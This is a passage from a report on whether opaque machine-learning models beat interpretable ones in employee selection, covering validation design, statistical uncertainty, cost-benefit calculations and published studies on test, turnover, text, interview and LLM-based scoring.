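The interpretable model must also be a good one. In one comparison in *XNNTab* (2025), an opaque ensemble scored 0.942 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a single decision tree scored 0.844, and logistic regression scored 0.476. A vendor that reported only the logistic regression would have made the gap look almost five times as large as it was with the decision tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs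 and short formulas found by automated search did best when the outcome was a number, such as a performance rating. No method was reliably ahead for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone stays a year. The company should therefore try an EBM and a regression for ratings, and several methods for retention.

The opaque model needs the same care. The current candidates are a tuned tree ensemble and a tabular foundation model, the type that leads the latest benchmarks. But rankings are a poor guide to the size of the advantage. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a rating that implies their model would beat an untuned random forest on about 98% of datasets, but it could do so with differences only in the third decimal place.

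Every model has settings to tune, such as the size of the lasso's penalty or the number of trees. If the company tries 200 settings and reports the best result, it will partly be reporting luck. Suppose all 200 were equally good and their measured validities varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best would look about 0.05 better than it was. Nested cross-validation prevents this:

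1. Split the employees into, say, three groups and set one aside.
2. Choose each model's settings by cross-validation within the other two groups, with the same number of attempts for each model.
3. Fit both models to those two groups with the chosen settings, and score the people in the group set aside.
4. Repeat until each group has been set aside once, then start again with a new random split.

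Erickson and colleagues use this design for small datasets, with ten random splits into three groups, eight-fold cross-validation inside each and up to 201 settings per model. They also average several versions of a model, which usually improves its predictions. An employer can average EBMs that predict a numerical rating without making them opaque, because the average of several curves is still one curve.

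The company then needs to measure how uncertain the difference is, which it can do with a paired bootstrap. A computer draws 300 people at random from the 300 in the study, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both models' validities for that draw and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. The computer must use the same draw for both models because a group of agents with unusually erratic ratings lowers both validities, and most of that effect cancels in the subtraction.

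The last test is on later applicants. The company freezes both models, scores the next year's intake and waits for the ratings. Random splits put people from the same years in every group, so they cannot show how well a model predicts after the software, the customers or the labour market change. TabArena excludes data that change over time, so a high rank there does not show this either. Cheng and colleagues also report results on a newer benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes tests across time.

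### What performance ratings can show

Two supervisors who rate the same agent often disagree, which limits the validity any model can show. The highest correlation a model can reach with a set of ratings is the square root of their reliability (the correlation between independent ratings of the same people). If reliability is 0.5, even a perfect prediction of true performance would correlate only 0.71 with one supervisor's ratings. Differences between models shrink by the same factor, so a true gain of 0.042 would appear as 0.03. The company can correct the estimated gain by dividing it by 0.71, but this increases the uncertainty by the same factor, so the gain is no easier to detect. It would do better to average two supervisors' ratings, which raises the limit to 0.82.

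A more awkward problem is that the company never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose it has hired the top 10% on its weighted sum, which has a validity of 0.30 among all applicants. Among the people hired, the sum's correlation with performance would be only about 0.13, because their scores vary much less. This restriction of range also biases the comparison in favour of the new model. If an opaque model had a validity of 0.33 among all applicants and its scores correlated 0.9 with the old ones, its correlation with performance among the people hired would be about 0.19. It would appear to improve on the weighted sum by 0.06, twice the true gain of 0.03.

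The usual statistical corrections for this assume linear relationships, but an opaque model's advantage is supposed to come from nonlinear ones. The better remedy is to collect both scores for a period without using either to hire, or to hire a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores. Either option somewhat lowers the performance of the people hired. The problem is smaller if the company tests employees it hired before it used these predictors.

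### What a gain is worth

Personnel psychologists usually estimate the annual value of a selection procedure as

value = number hired × validity × average standardised score of those hired × value of one standard deviation of performance

The call centre hires the top 10% of its applicants, whose average score is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If it used the weighted sum, which has a validity of 0.30, the average hire would perform 0.527 standard deviations better than an applicant picked at random. The opaque model, with a validity of 0.33, would raise that to 0.579. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year, the weighted sum is worth about $527,000 a year for 100 hires, and the opaque model would add about $53,000. The added value would shrink to about $24,000 if the company had to hire half its applicants, because it could be much less selective.

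The $10,000 is the weakest part of this calculation, since few employers know what better performance is worth to them. The calculation also assumes that everyone offered the job accepts it and stays for the year.

The company must also be able to tell whether the gain is real. With 300 people in the validation sample, the standard error of a validity of 0.30 is (1 - 0.30²)/√299, or about 0.053, which is larger than the gain of 0.03. If the company tests both models on the same people and the models' scores correlate 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.024, compared with 0.074 if it tests each model on a different 300 people. Even 0.024 is too large to show reliably that a gain of 0.03 is real. The table shows what the company could conclude from a measured gain of exactly 0.03 with different numbers of rated people.

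| People with ratings | 95% interval for the gain in validity | Annual value for 100 hires |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | -0.018 to 0.078 | -$31,000 to $137,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 to 0.056 | $7,000 to $99,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.011 to 0.049 | $20,000 to $85,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.042 | $32,000 to $73,000 |

The company would need about 1,560 people with ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03. At 100 hires a year, that would take more than 15 years, and the job would have changed by then.

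### When a gain justifies an opaque model

An opaque model has costs that an interpretable one avoids, such as checking its post-hoc explanations and defending them if an applicant complains. If these costs were $20,000 a year at the call centre, the opaque model would have to raise validity by at least 0.011 to pay for itself. A reasonable rule is to use it only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its gain over a well-tuned interpretable model, measured on later applicants, is above that break-even point. To meet this rule, the call centre would need a measured gain of 0.03 in a sample of about 2,000 people with ratings.

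A company that cares about its average return should take the opaque model if the expected gain exceeds the cost, whether or not the result is statistically significant. The measured gain is worth $53,000 against a cost of $20,000, but it is probably an overestimate. If experience with similar jobs suggested that most gains fall within about 0.02 of zero, a measured gain of 0.03 from 300 people should count as only about 0.012. That is worth $21,000, so the company would barely break even. The calculation also leaves out applicants, who bear much of the harm when nobody can explain a mistake. Two models whose scores correlate 0.9 would choose different people for about 30 of 100 jobs. The company should have a better reason for rejecting 30 people than a difference in accuracy it can't distinguish from chance.

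A large employer could reach the opposite conclusion by the same rule. A company that hired 5,000 people a year from 50,000 applicants could measure the gain within a year or two. A gain of 0.03 would be worth about $2.6 million a year, and the lower end of the interval would be worth $1.6 million. If the gain held up on later applicants, it would easily pay for careful explanation and auditing.

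Higher validity helps only if it leads to better decisions. Fazelpour warns against treating a model's accuracy as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Recruiters who can't see why a candidate scored badly may overrule the score too often, or miss an obvious error that a readable model would have exposed. If recruiters can overrule the scores, the company should also compare the job performance of the people recruiters choose when using each model.

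Most small employers will never have enough data to run this test, so they have to rely on the vendor. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that sell opaque models to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same problem. No law on hiring requires this, but a buyer can put it in the contract. The vendor should supply the validity of both models on the same later applicants, the interval for the difference, and a description of how it tuned the interpretable model. If the vendor can't, a small employer has little reason to accept a model it can't interpret.

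## What comparisons on personnel data have found

Researchers have published only a handful of comparisons between readable and opaque models on personnel data. When the task is to predict performance ratings from a few test scores, opaque models have done little better than regression and sometimes worse. Flexible methods help more when a model uses dozens or hundreds of separate questionnaire answers, but some of the methods that help are readable. The largest advantage for an opaque model comes from a study of resignations among existing staff, in which the model used many facts that no employer knows about an applicant.

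### Test scores and performance ratings

Allen, Affourtit and Reddock (2020), in *The Machines Aren't Taking Over (Yet)*, compared models in a situation close to the call centre's. The 202 employees they studied worked for an American telecommunications company and had completed 20 scales of a questionnaire about their behaviour at work. Supervisors answered five questions about each person's overall performance, and the researchers combined the answers into one rating. They then split the employees at random 100 times, each time fitting every model to 70% of them and testing it on the other 30%.

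| Model | Average correlation with supervisors' ratings | Standard deviation across the 100 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 20 scales | 0.173 | 0.104 |
| Score from the six most predictive scales | 0.159 | 0.117 |
| Ridge regression | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Random forest | 0.055 | 0.112 |

Ordinary regression did best, and the random forest was close to useless. Ridge regression is the elastic net with only its squared penalty. It becomes ordinary regression when the penalty is zero, so a well-tuned ridge model should rarely do much worse than ordinary regression. Ridge probably did poorly here because tuning is unreliable with about 141 people in the training group.

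The researchers also had a second criterion for 169 of the employees, a score for the quality of their messages to customers. Ridge regression predicted this score best, with a correlation of 0.233, followed by the six scales at 0.208 and then the random forest. A readable model therefore did best on both criteria, though it was a different model each time.

This is one small study. If the regression's scores and the forest's scores correlated 0.7, the standard error of the difference between their validities would be about 0.055, so the gap of 0.118 would be about twice its standard error. The paper's significance tests overstate the certainty of its results because they treat the 100 splits as independent, although every split contains the same 202 people. Two of the three authors worked for SHL, which sells employment tests. But the sample is about as large as employers typically have.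 Allen and colleagues cite a review in which studies relating job performance to personal characteristics averaged roughly 160 to 200 people.

Opaque models did even worse when the researchers trained them on a "profile" of top performers, as many consultancies do. Practitioners had told the researchers that such profiles often come from a very small group, so they used ten top and ten bottom performers. They trained a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups. When they chose the twenty people from supervisors' answers to a single question, as a busy company might, the model's scores correlated 0.020 with performance. For a random forest trained on people chosen in the same way, the correlation was -0.030. An employer whose vendor offers a model based on its ten best agents should ask how well it predicts everyone else's performance.

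Flexible models have a better chance of outperforming linear regression when the sample is larger. In *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality-Job Performance Relations*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) studied 1,190 employees. The employees worked for a pharmaceutical company, according to the Fox School of Business's summary of the same title (2026). The study compared linear regression with several nonlinear methods, including support vector machines and gradient boosting, which adds up small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It made the comparison with five broad personality factors and again with facets, the narrower traits within each factor, such as order, deliberation and self-discipline within conscientiousness. The nonlinear methods predicted performance slightly but consistently better than linear regression when they used the facets,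 but no better when they used the factors.

Yet the clearest curve was for conscientiousness, one of the factors. Performance rose with conscientiousness and then levelled off among extremely conscientious people. The call centre's hypothetical GAM had a similar curve, which made individual scores fairer but barely improved validity.

The result for facets is harder to explain, because most facets showed little sign of nonlinear effects or interactions. Many small effects of these kinds may have added up. The nonlinear methods may also have handled overlapping facets better. An elastic net can also handle overlap, so an employer should try one on its facet scores before concluding that it needs an opaque model.

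The word "consistently" also suggests stronger evidence than there is, because all the methods were tested on the same people. With 1,190 employees and two models whose scores correlate 0.9, a gain in validity must exceed about 0.024 for its 95% interval to exclude zero, and a slight gain could easily be smaller than that.

The important facets also differed by job. Straightforwardness and altruism mattered more in corporate sales, and positive emotionality mattered more in individual sales. A single regression for both jobs would not show this difference, but the company could fit a separate regression for each job and still interpret both.

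*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) includes a study that used assessments to predict the performance and turnover of warehouse workers. Campion and Campion (2023) conclude from this study that machine learning may bring only marginal gains when the data are highly structured, as multiple-choice answers are. Their paper, *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, introduces the special journal issue in which the study appeared. They valued the study partly because its results were unexceptional. Journals tend to publish striking results, so a reader who counts only published successes will overestimate what machine learning adds.

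Campion is more favourable in his newer review, where he writes that machine learning predicts job performance as well as existing hiring procedures or better, with correlations of about 0.20 before statistical corrections. But many of the studies he reviews used machine learning to score written or spoken answers that employers had previously left to human raters or ignored. A gain from adding this information does not show that an opaque model is better at combining the information employers already used. On that question, he says future research should identify when machine learning has an advantage.

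### Separate items and small samples

A questionnaire with 100 questions usually produces a few scale scores, each the sum or average of a group of answers. A model can use the scales, or it can give each answer (psychologists call it an item) its own weight. Items contain more information, because some questions predict performance better than others on the same scale. Using them also makes it much easier for a model to fit chance patterns in the data.

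*A simulation of the impacts of machine learning* (Landers, Auer and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary regression with newer methods on artificial data. It simulated the scores of 1.2 billion participants in validation studies, across 31,752 combinations of system designs and scoring decisions, and tested the methods on simulated people whose data had not been used to fit the models. With scale scores, the newer methods predicted better on average only when there were fewer than about three employees per scale. With item scores, several of them consistently predicted better than ordinary regression, especially the elastic net and the random forest. Campion and Campion put the corresponding threshold at about 14 employees per item.

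By this rule, machine learning would help the call centre, which has three scores, only if it fitted its model to fewer than nine people. A company that used 100 separate items would benefit if it had up to about 1,400 employees.

A calculation shows why items cause ordinary regression so much trouble. Suppose that the best possible weighted sum has a validity of 0.34, whether the company uses 3 scores or 50 items. A standard approximation gives the validity to expect among new applicants once the company has estimated the weights:

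| Employees used to fit the regression | 3 scores | 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 700 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

With 150 employees, the regression on items loses half its validity because it fits chance patterns in the data. Any method that restrains the weights can recover some of this loss, including transparent methods such as the elastic net, which produces a weighted sum. The advantage that Landers and colleagues found for items therefore does not by itself justify a random forest. They also report that the most consistently valuable improvement over regression came from dropping predictors, which gives the employer a shorter test and formula.

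Weighting items separately does make a score harder to explain, because a person can read the weight on each of 60 answers but will find it harder to say what the total measures. According to Campion and Campion, evidence that a scale measures a trait applies to the whole scale and does not automatically carry over to its items when a model weights them separately. If the call centre scored its conscientiousness questionnaire this way, and some answers got weights near or below zero, the company could no longer simply tell applicants that the questionnaire had measured how conscientious they were.

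The same distinction helps to explain some early optimism. HumRRO, a research organisation that works on hiring, credited three of its staff with a prize-winning 2018 article showing that machine learning could outperform regression. According to Campion and Campion, that article concerned biodata items, which are questions about a person's background and experience. Later simulations also found a gain on this kind of data.

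A simulation can only reflect the relationships its designers build into it. If real job performance depends on interactions missing from the simulated data, flexible models could do better than Landers and colleagues suggest. Settling that question requires data from real employees.

### The SIOP competition

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2021) reported that more than 200 teams had submitted over 1,500 models to its third machine-learning competition, which used data on employees of a Fortune 100 company. *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration for Fair Algorithmic Hiring*, by Shin and Liu, identifies the company as Walmart and describes data on 7,890 employees, with three kinds of predictors: answers about work scenarios, work history and personality. The data also recorded whether each person was a high performer, whether they stayed for a set period, and whether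 the company would hire them again.

Harman and Scheuerman (2023) reported that simple rules beat machine learning on these data. Many teams competed, so a lack of effort on the machine-learning side is unlikely to explain the result. However, SIOP (2021) had told entrants that it would rank models on how well they predicted performance while remaining fair, so teams had a reason to give up some accuracy for smaller group differences. A simple rule could therefore beat their models on the competition's criteria without predicting performance better.

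The outcomes were also hard to predict. Shin and Liu tried several algorithms, whose predictions of whether the company would hire someone again correlated only 0.18 on average with the recorded answers. The algorithms did much better at predicting who stayed, with 84% of predictions correct. Shin and Liu suggest that this is because retention is a fact, while the other two outcomes are somebody's opinion. That may well be right, but the 84% is weak evidence without the share of employees who stayed. If 84% stayed, a model that predicted "stays" for everyone would score just as well.

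Only 30% of their predictions for high performers were correct on average, so reversing them would have given 70% accuracy. This suggests a problem with the models or the measure, so the result is poor evidence that high performance is unpredictable. The correlation of 0.18 is more believable because it is close to what Allen and colleagues found at the telecommunications company.

### Resignations at a German agency

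The strongest evidence for opaque models comes from Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli (2024), in *Machine learning with real-world HR data*. They followed about 20,000 employees of a German federal agency over 36 months. Each of their 679,463 rows described one employee in one month, with 27 predictors such as age, commuting distance, salary, sick days and the national unemployment rate. The models predicted whether the employee would resign within the next six months, which happened in fewer than 1% of the rows. They fitted eight kinds of model to the earlier months and tested them on July to December 2020.

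The table shows seven of the eight. The ranking score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Ranking score | Share of leavers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.87 | 54% | 18% |
| Generalised boosted machine | 0.87 | 34% | 18% |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.85 | 36% | 18% |
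| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 9% | 23% |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 9% | 20% |
| Single decision tree | 0.68 | 15% | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 16% | 17% |

The three tree ensembles clearly beat every readable model. The neural network, which is just as opaque, did worse than logistic regression.

Heidemann and colleagues emphasise that the random forest found 598 of the 1,111 leaver rows in the test months and the single tree only 171. This exaggerates the difference between the models, because the forest also flagged far more rows, 3,398 against 736. The agency could have caught more leavers with the tree or the regression by lowering the threshold, though with more false alarms. The ranking score does not depend on a threshold, and on that measure the forest still had a large lead, 0.10, over logistic regression, the best readable model.

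The random forest's advantage over the regression may be partly an artefact of how the researchers divided the data. They describe the training data as the first 24 months between January 2018 and June 2020, but that period lasts 30 months. If the training data ran to June 2020, someone who resigned that September would have counted as a leaver in both the training rows for spring and the test rows for July and August. A random forest could have identified that person by an unusual combination of salary, age and commuting distance, whereas a regression with 27 predictors has too few coefficients to memorise individuals. If the training data stopped in December 2019, the same resignation could not have appeared in both sets.

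The test also contains fewer people than rows. One leaver can account for six monthly rows, so the 1,111 rows could represent as few as 186 people. Even with 186 people, a gap of 0.10 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but any margin of error that treats each row as a separate person is too small.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison included no generalized additive model (GAM). Heidemann and colleagues used post-hoc methods to examine the patterns the forest had learned, and found them fairly simple. The risk of resignation rose with commuting distance up to about 15 kilometres, then slowly declined. It was high for both short and long service and lower in between. It fell with age among men and rose with age among women. A straight line can't represent any of these patterns properly, but a GAM could show the first two as curves and the third as a single term combining age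 and sex, and still be easy to read. The study shows that linear models lost a good deal of accuracy at this agency, but not that a readable model had to lose it.

Its results also transfer poorly to hiring. An applicant has no length of service with the company, and the employer can't know how many sick days they will take next month. Using some of the other predictors, such as age and number of children, would expose the employer to discrimination claims. The findings are more useful to an employer that wants to know which departments are about to lose people.

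Heidemann and colleagues contrast their result with two earlier turnover studies in which complex models had little or no advantage over simple ones. Those studies used artificial data, which may have lacked the complications of real careers.

### Why the gap is small in some data and large in others

Put side by side, the studies mostly agree about when an opaque model helps.

| Study | Data | Criterion | Result for opaque models |
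|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | 202 employees, 20 scales | Supervisors' ratings | Worse than regression |
| Song and colleagues | 1,190 employees, five personality factors | Job performance | No better than regression |
| Song and colleagues | The same employees, personality facets | Job performance | Slightly better than regression |
| Landers and colleagues | Simulated applicants, scales | Job performance | Better only with very few people per scale |
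| Landers and colleagues | Simulated applicants, items | Job performance | Random forest better than regression, but so was the elastic net |
| Heidemann and colleagues | 679,463 employee-months, 27 predictors | Resignation within six months | Tree ensembles much better than regression |

Psychologists design a test scale so that a higher score means more of something useful, and they discard questions that don't fit this pattern. As a result, most of the relationship between scores and performance is close to a straight line before a model is fitted. Measures such as commuting distance and length of service weren't designed as predictors, so a model has to estimate the shape of each relationship from the data.

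An interaction between two predictors has to be strong before it improves prediction much. Suppose the call centre's true formula also contained a term for the work sample multiplied by the interview. With a weight of 0.05, the term would raise the best possible validity by only 0.004. To raise it by 0.03, the term would need a weight of about 0.145, more than the weight on conscientiousness. A good interview would then count about six times as much for someone one standard deviation above average on the work sample as for someone one standard deviation below. An effect that large is possible, but the company would probably have noticed it, and an analyst could add it to the regression as a single term.

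The German agency's data also suited flexible models because it had hundreds of thousands of rows and covered resignations, which are recorded facts and so less noisy than supervisors' ratings. The number of leavers still limited what a model could learn, because a thousand more rows about people who stayed would add little information.

Small samples can make machine learning look useful for a different reason. When a company has too few people for its number of predictors, ordinary regression overfits, and almost any method that limits overfitting will predict better. A vendor might present such a result as evidence of hidden patterns in the data. Adding an elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, to the comparison tests that claim. If it predicts as well as the opaque model, the gain came from limiting overfitting, and the company can get the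 same gain from a model that people can read.

Campion and Campion advise employers to compare several methods with ordinary regression and then use the simplest one that performs well enough. They doubt that a small increase in validity justifies using a method that is much harder to explain. They add that American courts decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to hear, and that this decision may depend heavily on whether laypeople can understand the method.

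### What newer models change

Both sides of these comparisons are now somewhat dated, because neither Allen and colleagues nor Heidemann and colleagues tested explainable boosting machines or tabular foundation models. The random forest that did so badly was trained only on data from 141 people. A pretrained model might avoid most of that loss in accuracy, although the TabArena benchmark included no datasets as small as a typical validation study.

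If performance rises in nearly a straight line with a few test scores, even a perfect model can predict it only slightly better than regression does. Song and colleagues' result for the five personality factors suggests that the relationship is often this close to linear. Newer opaque models can improve more on regression when they use individual test items, personality facets or administrative records.

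Newer readable models have outperformed older ones on the same kinds of data. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests outside hiring, additive models closed about half the gap between linear and opaque models. If an additive model did the same at the German agency, its ranking score would be about 0.82, and a term for the interaction between age and sex might raise it further. An employer that wants to predict resignations should therefore ask for the comparison to include an explainable boosting machine, which is a type of additive model. It should also make sure that nobody appears in both the training and test data.

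## Scoring résumés, written answers and interviews

The comparisons between regression and opaque models used predefined predictors, such as a personality scale or commuting distance. Software that scores written answers or recorded interviews first has to turn the words into numbers, so an explanation of the score has to cover how the software made those numbers as well as how it combined them.

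*A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that résumés and job descriptions often use different terms for the same concept and leave some skills implicit. An applicant who writes "I ran the returns desk every Saturday" has almost certainly dealt with angry customers, though the sentence doesn't say so. A recruiter makes that inference without noticing, but software needs a method for it, and the better methods are harder to interpret.

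Most of these systems learn from human ratings instead of job performance. Trained raters score several hundred or several thousand answers, and the software learns to reproduce their scores. An employer can collect ratings for every applicant, but can measure job performance only for the people it hires. However, the software will predict performance only if the raters' scores do.

### Counting words and phrases

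Suppose the call centre asks applicants to describe a time they dealt with an angry customer, and raters score the answers from 1 to 5. The simplest software drops words like "the", reduces "apologised" and "apologising" to one form, and counts how often each remaining word or short phrase appears. This gives a table with one row per applicant and one column per term. A regression then finds a weight for each term. A tiny version might be

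rating = 2.4 + 0.5(apologise) + 0.3(order) + 0.2(refund)

An applicant who wrote "I apologised and found her order while she was talking" would score 2.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 3.2. Anyone can check that sum, although a real model may have thousands of terms.

*Initial Investigation Into Computer Scoring of Candidate Essays for Personnel Selection* (Campion, Campion and colleagues, 2016) tested a more elaborate version at a large US government employer. The program also grouped terms that tend to occur together, so an essay could score for leadership without using the word. The data covered 41,429 candidates, each of whom had written a 200-word account of past accomplishments for each of six competencies (job-related skills such as leadership). The program's scores correlated 0.64 on average with the raters' scores, according to Koenig and colleagues. The raters had also seen each candidate's education,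 work experience and test results, so the program was copying judgments based on more than the essays. One of the four authors worked for a firm called Campion Services.

A word count ignores context, so "I never apologise" would earn the same 0.5 as a real apology unless the formula also had a term for "never". The explanation can also be accurate but useless to applicants. If the call centre told people they lost points for not writing "apologise", the next applicants would just add the word.

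Readable inputs don't guarantee a readable model either. In one study, Koenig and colleagues fed word counts to a tree ensemble. A person could list the words that most affected its scores but could not calculate a score by hand.

### Representing an answer with a neural network

Neural language models handle context better. BERT-family models learn from large amounts of text to represent each word as numbers that depend on the words around it, so "hold" gets different numbers in "I put her on hold" and "I hold a certificate". A typical version passes the answer through 12 layers and represents it as 768 numbers. A regression then weights those numbers to predict the raters' scores. Developers often adjust the network at the same time. In one model that Koenig and colleagues used, this meant adjusting about 124 million parameters.

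The final regression is as exact as the call centre's formula, but its inputs have no names. Campion bases the claim that such models are not black boxes on descriptions that methods such as SHAP produce afterwards. According to one study in Koenig and colleagues' article, people can identify the words and phrases behind a network's scores, but according to another, there is no easy way to do so, and managers could instead be shown examples of answers that scored very high or very low.

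The second of these studies compared the two approaches. Managers and applicants for management jobs had answered emails in a simulated job, and assessors had scored the replies. The researchers trained the models on 2,522 people and tested them on another 630. On average, scores from word counts correlated 0.65 with the assessors' scores, and scores from the network correlated 0.69. For 156 managers with performance ratings, the validities for coaching and influencing were 0.25 and 0.22 with word counts, and 0.27 and 0.24 with the network. With so few people, a gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. The researchers accept that some organisations may prefer to give up a modest gain for a model that is easier to interpret.

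Both methods gave higher scores to longer answers. Length correlated 0.50 with the assessors' scores and 0.74 with the network's. When a model drops the assessors' random errors, its scores correlate more strongly with anything they responded to consistently, so the network's higher figure is not in itself evidence of a bias towards wordy applicants. If the network had given length the same importance as the assessors did, its scores would have correlated about 0.81 with length. The assessors may have been right to prefer longer answers, because the exercises asked for several things at once. An applicant who scored badly mainly because of a short answer should still be told that this was the reason.

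A network can also score answers less accurately when the question changes. Koenig and colleagues tested this with 7,017 answers to seven questions, all meant to show how well applicants serve customers. When the network was trained on answers to the same question, its scores correlated 0.75 with the raters' scores on average. When it was trained on 800 answers to other questions from the same kind of assessment, the average fell to 0.49, and the correlation for one interview question fell to 0.16. When a quarter to a third of the 800 answers came from the new question, the average rose to 0.65 and the correlation for that interview question rose to 0.61. An employer that rewrites its interview questions should therefore have people rate some of the new answers before it relies on the network's scores.

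### Voices and faces

Software can also use an applicant's tone of voice and facial movements. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues used both to estimate the personalities of 1,073 people from mock interviews. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* describes some evidence that models trained on observers' reports of personality are valid. Campion concludes from the research so far that faces and voices add little to prediction, and that few reputable vendors still sell products that score them.

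*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from HireVue, which sells automated video interviews. The system scores only the applicant's words, partly because earlier models that used non-verbal behaviour had shown larger group differences. Leaving out the sound makes the predictors easier to defend, but accent can still affect a score through errors in the transcript. In a study by Amazon researchers that Koenig and colleagues include, the speech recogniser's error rate was 11% for American-accented English, 18% for Indian-accented English and 21% for Chinese-accented English. An applicant who disputes a score should be able to see the transcript.

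### Whether the scores predict performance

Three studies by Koenig and colleagues and one by Liff and colleagues compared neural scores with both human ratings and current or later performance. The correlations are uncorrected.

| What the software scored | People with performance data | Correlation with human raters | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' emails in a simulated job | 156 | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.24 to 0.27 |
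| Written answers from applicants for management jobs | 260 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Spoken answers from staff at a technology company | 290 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Video interviews at five organisations | Not pooled into one sample | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The software matched its raters about equally well in all four, but its validity varied from 0.07 to 0.27. Some of that variation is chance. The 95% interval runs from about -0.05 to 0.19 for the result of 0.07, and from about 0.12 to 0.41 for the result of 0.27. Even so, a vendor that advertises close agreement with experts has not shown that its scores predict performance.

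The result of 0.07 may even be too high, because the employer picked two of five competency scores partly for their stronger relationship to performance in the same data. Nobody had measured how well the human ratings predicted performance, so the network may have accurately copied raters who were looking for the wrong things. The researchers advise using such scores only to supplement a well-validated assessment. In this employer's system, they made up about 10% of the total.

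In the email study, the software predicted better than the assessors it had learned from, partly because it was more consistent. The assessors' scores had validities of 0.16 for coaching and 0.19 for influencing. A single assessor's score for an exercise had a reliability of about 0.51, which would reduce a validity of 0.22 to 0.16. Training a model on many assessors' scores removes much of that noise. The remaining difference, between 0.22 and 0.27, is too small to mean much in a sample of 156 people. In the technology company, human and computer scores predicted performance about equally well (0.13 and 0.12).

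Campion judges machine-learning scores comparable in validity to mental-ability tests, whose validity he puts at about 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected. Two of the four studies in the table exceed the uncorrected figure, but the other two are well below it, at 0.07 and 0.12. The corrected figure should be read with the same caution as older estimates for work samples, because the corrections can be large. At the technology company, they raised the validity from 0.12 to 0.23. A buyer comparing two products should use uncorrected figures for both, or check that the vendors made the same corrections.

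Much of this evidence comes from organisations that sell or use the software. Koenig and colleagues' paper has 24 authors, 16 of whom worked for companies, including Amazon and two firms that sell assessments. Four of the five authors on Liff and colleagues' paper worked for HireVue. These affiliations do not make the results wrong, and the article that reports 0.07 has five authors from one of those assessment firms. But independent work is sometimes less favourable. Liff and colleagues found that applicants who took a second interview about six weeks later got fairly similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.72, whereas *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), an academic study of video interviews, found that its algorithm's scores were less stable over seven months than personnel selection normally requires. The longer gap may account for some of the difference.

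### Asking a language model for a score and reasons

An employer can now skip the training and give an LLM the job description, the rating scale and the applicant's answer, then ask for a score with reasons. It might reply: "3 out of 5. The applicant stayed polite but did not check whether the customer was satisfied." This looks much more like an explanation than 768 numbers do, and a recruiter can set it up in an afternoon. The risk is that nobody has to collect human ratings, so nobody finds out how well the LLM's scores match them.

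In mid-2025, Campion doubted that a recruiter who pasted an interview answer into ChatGPT would get a score accurate enough to replace human judgment. He noted that results depend on the wording of the instructions, and that researchers had not yet published their comparisons with purpose-built models. LLMs have improved a great deal since then and may well match raters better. But scores that match raters' closely may still predict performance poorly, as in the study with a match of 0.77 and a validity of 0.07. An employer should therefore ask for the correlation with performance, and for a guarantee that the vendor will repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

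LLM scores for different skills can also overlap. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people answered 12 interview questions in writing, and an LLM rated them on an 11-point scale for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The scores were substantially correlated with one another. Some of this correlation may reflect real links between the skills, since people who communicate well often lead well. But the LLM may also have formed one general impression of each answer and based all four scores on it, as human raters often do. In that case, an explanation that gave the four scores as separate reasons would make the LLM's judgment seem more detailed than it was.

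Applicants can use the same tools to write their answers. In Campion's experience, people who submit AI-generated answers for highly skilled jobs tend to score too low to be hired, because the answers are generic. He warns that for jobs that need less skill, a generated answer may be good enough to hide weak language skills. The call centre would then have a score, and perhaps an accurate explanation of it, for an answer the applicant did not write. A simulated call is harder to fake than a typed answer, which is another reason to prefer it.

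### Scoring competencies separately

One compromise is to use the opaque model, a neural network or LLM, only to score several competencies that the job analysis supports. People check each score against human ratings, and a simple formula combines the scores. Amazon's researchers trained a network to score seven skills, including active listening and decision-making, rather than to predict performance directly. They considered this easier to relate to the job, to explain and to defend in court.

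Liff and colleagues describe a similar system with 15 competencies, from which an employer chooses a few after a job analysis. At a healthcare company's call centre, 259 agents answered interview questions on camera. The software scored their communication, composure, dependability, problem solving and team orientation, computing each score with a regression on word counts and neural representations of the answers. The researchers then added the five scores and compared the total with customers' satisfaction ratings.

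In this report's call-centre example, software could score problem solving (P) and composure (M) from the transcript of the simulated call. The formula might then replace 0.25W with 0.15P + 0.10M. If the applicant had P = 1.2 and M = 0.2, those terms would add 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, and the overall score would still be 0.12. From the formula, the company can tell the applicant exactly how much each competency counted, but not why their composure score was 0.2 rather than 1.2.

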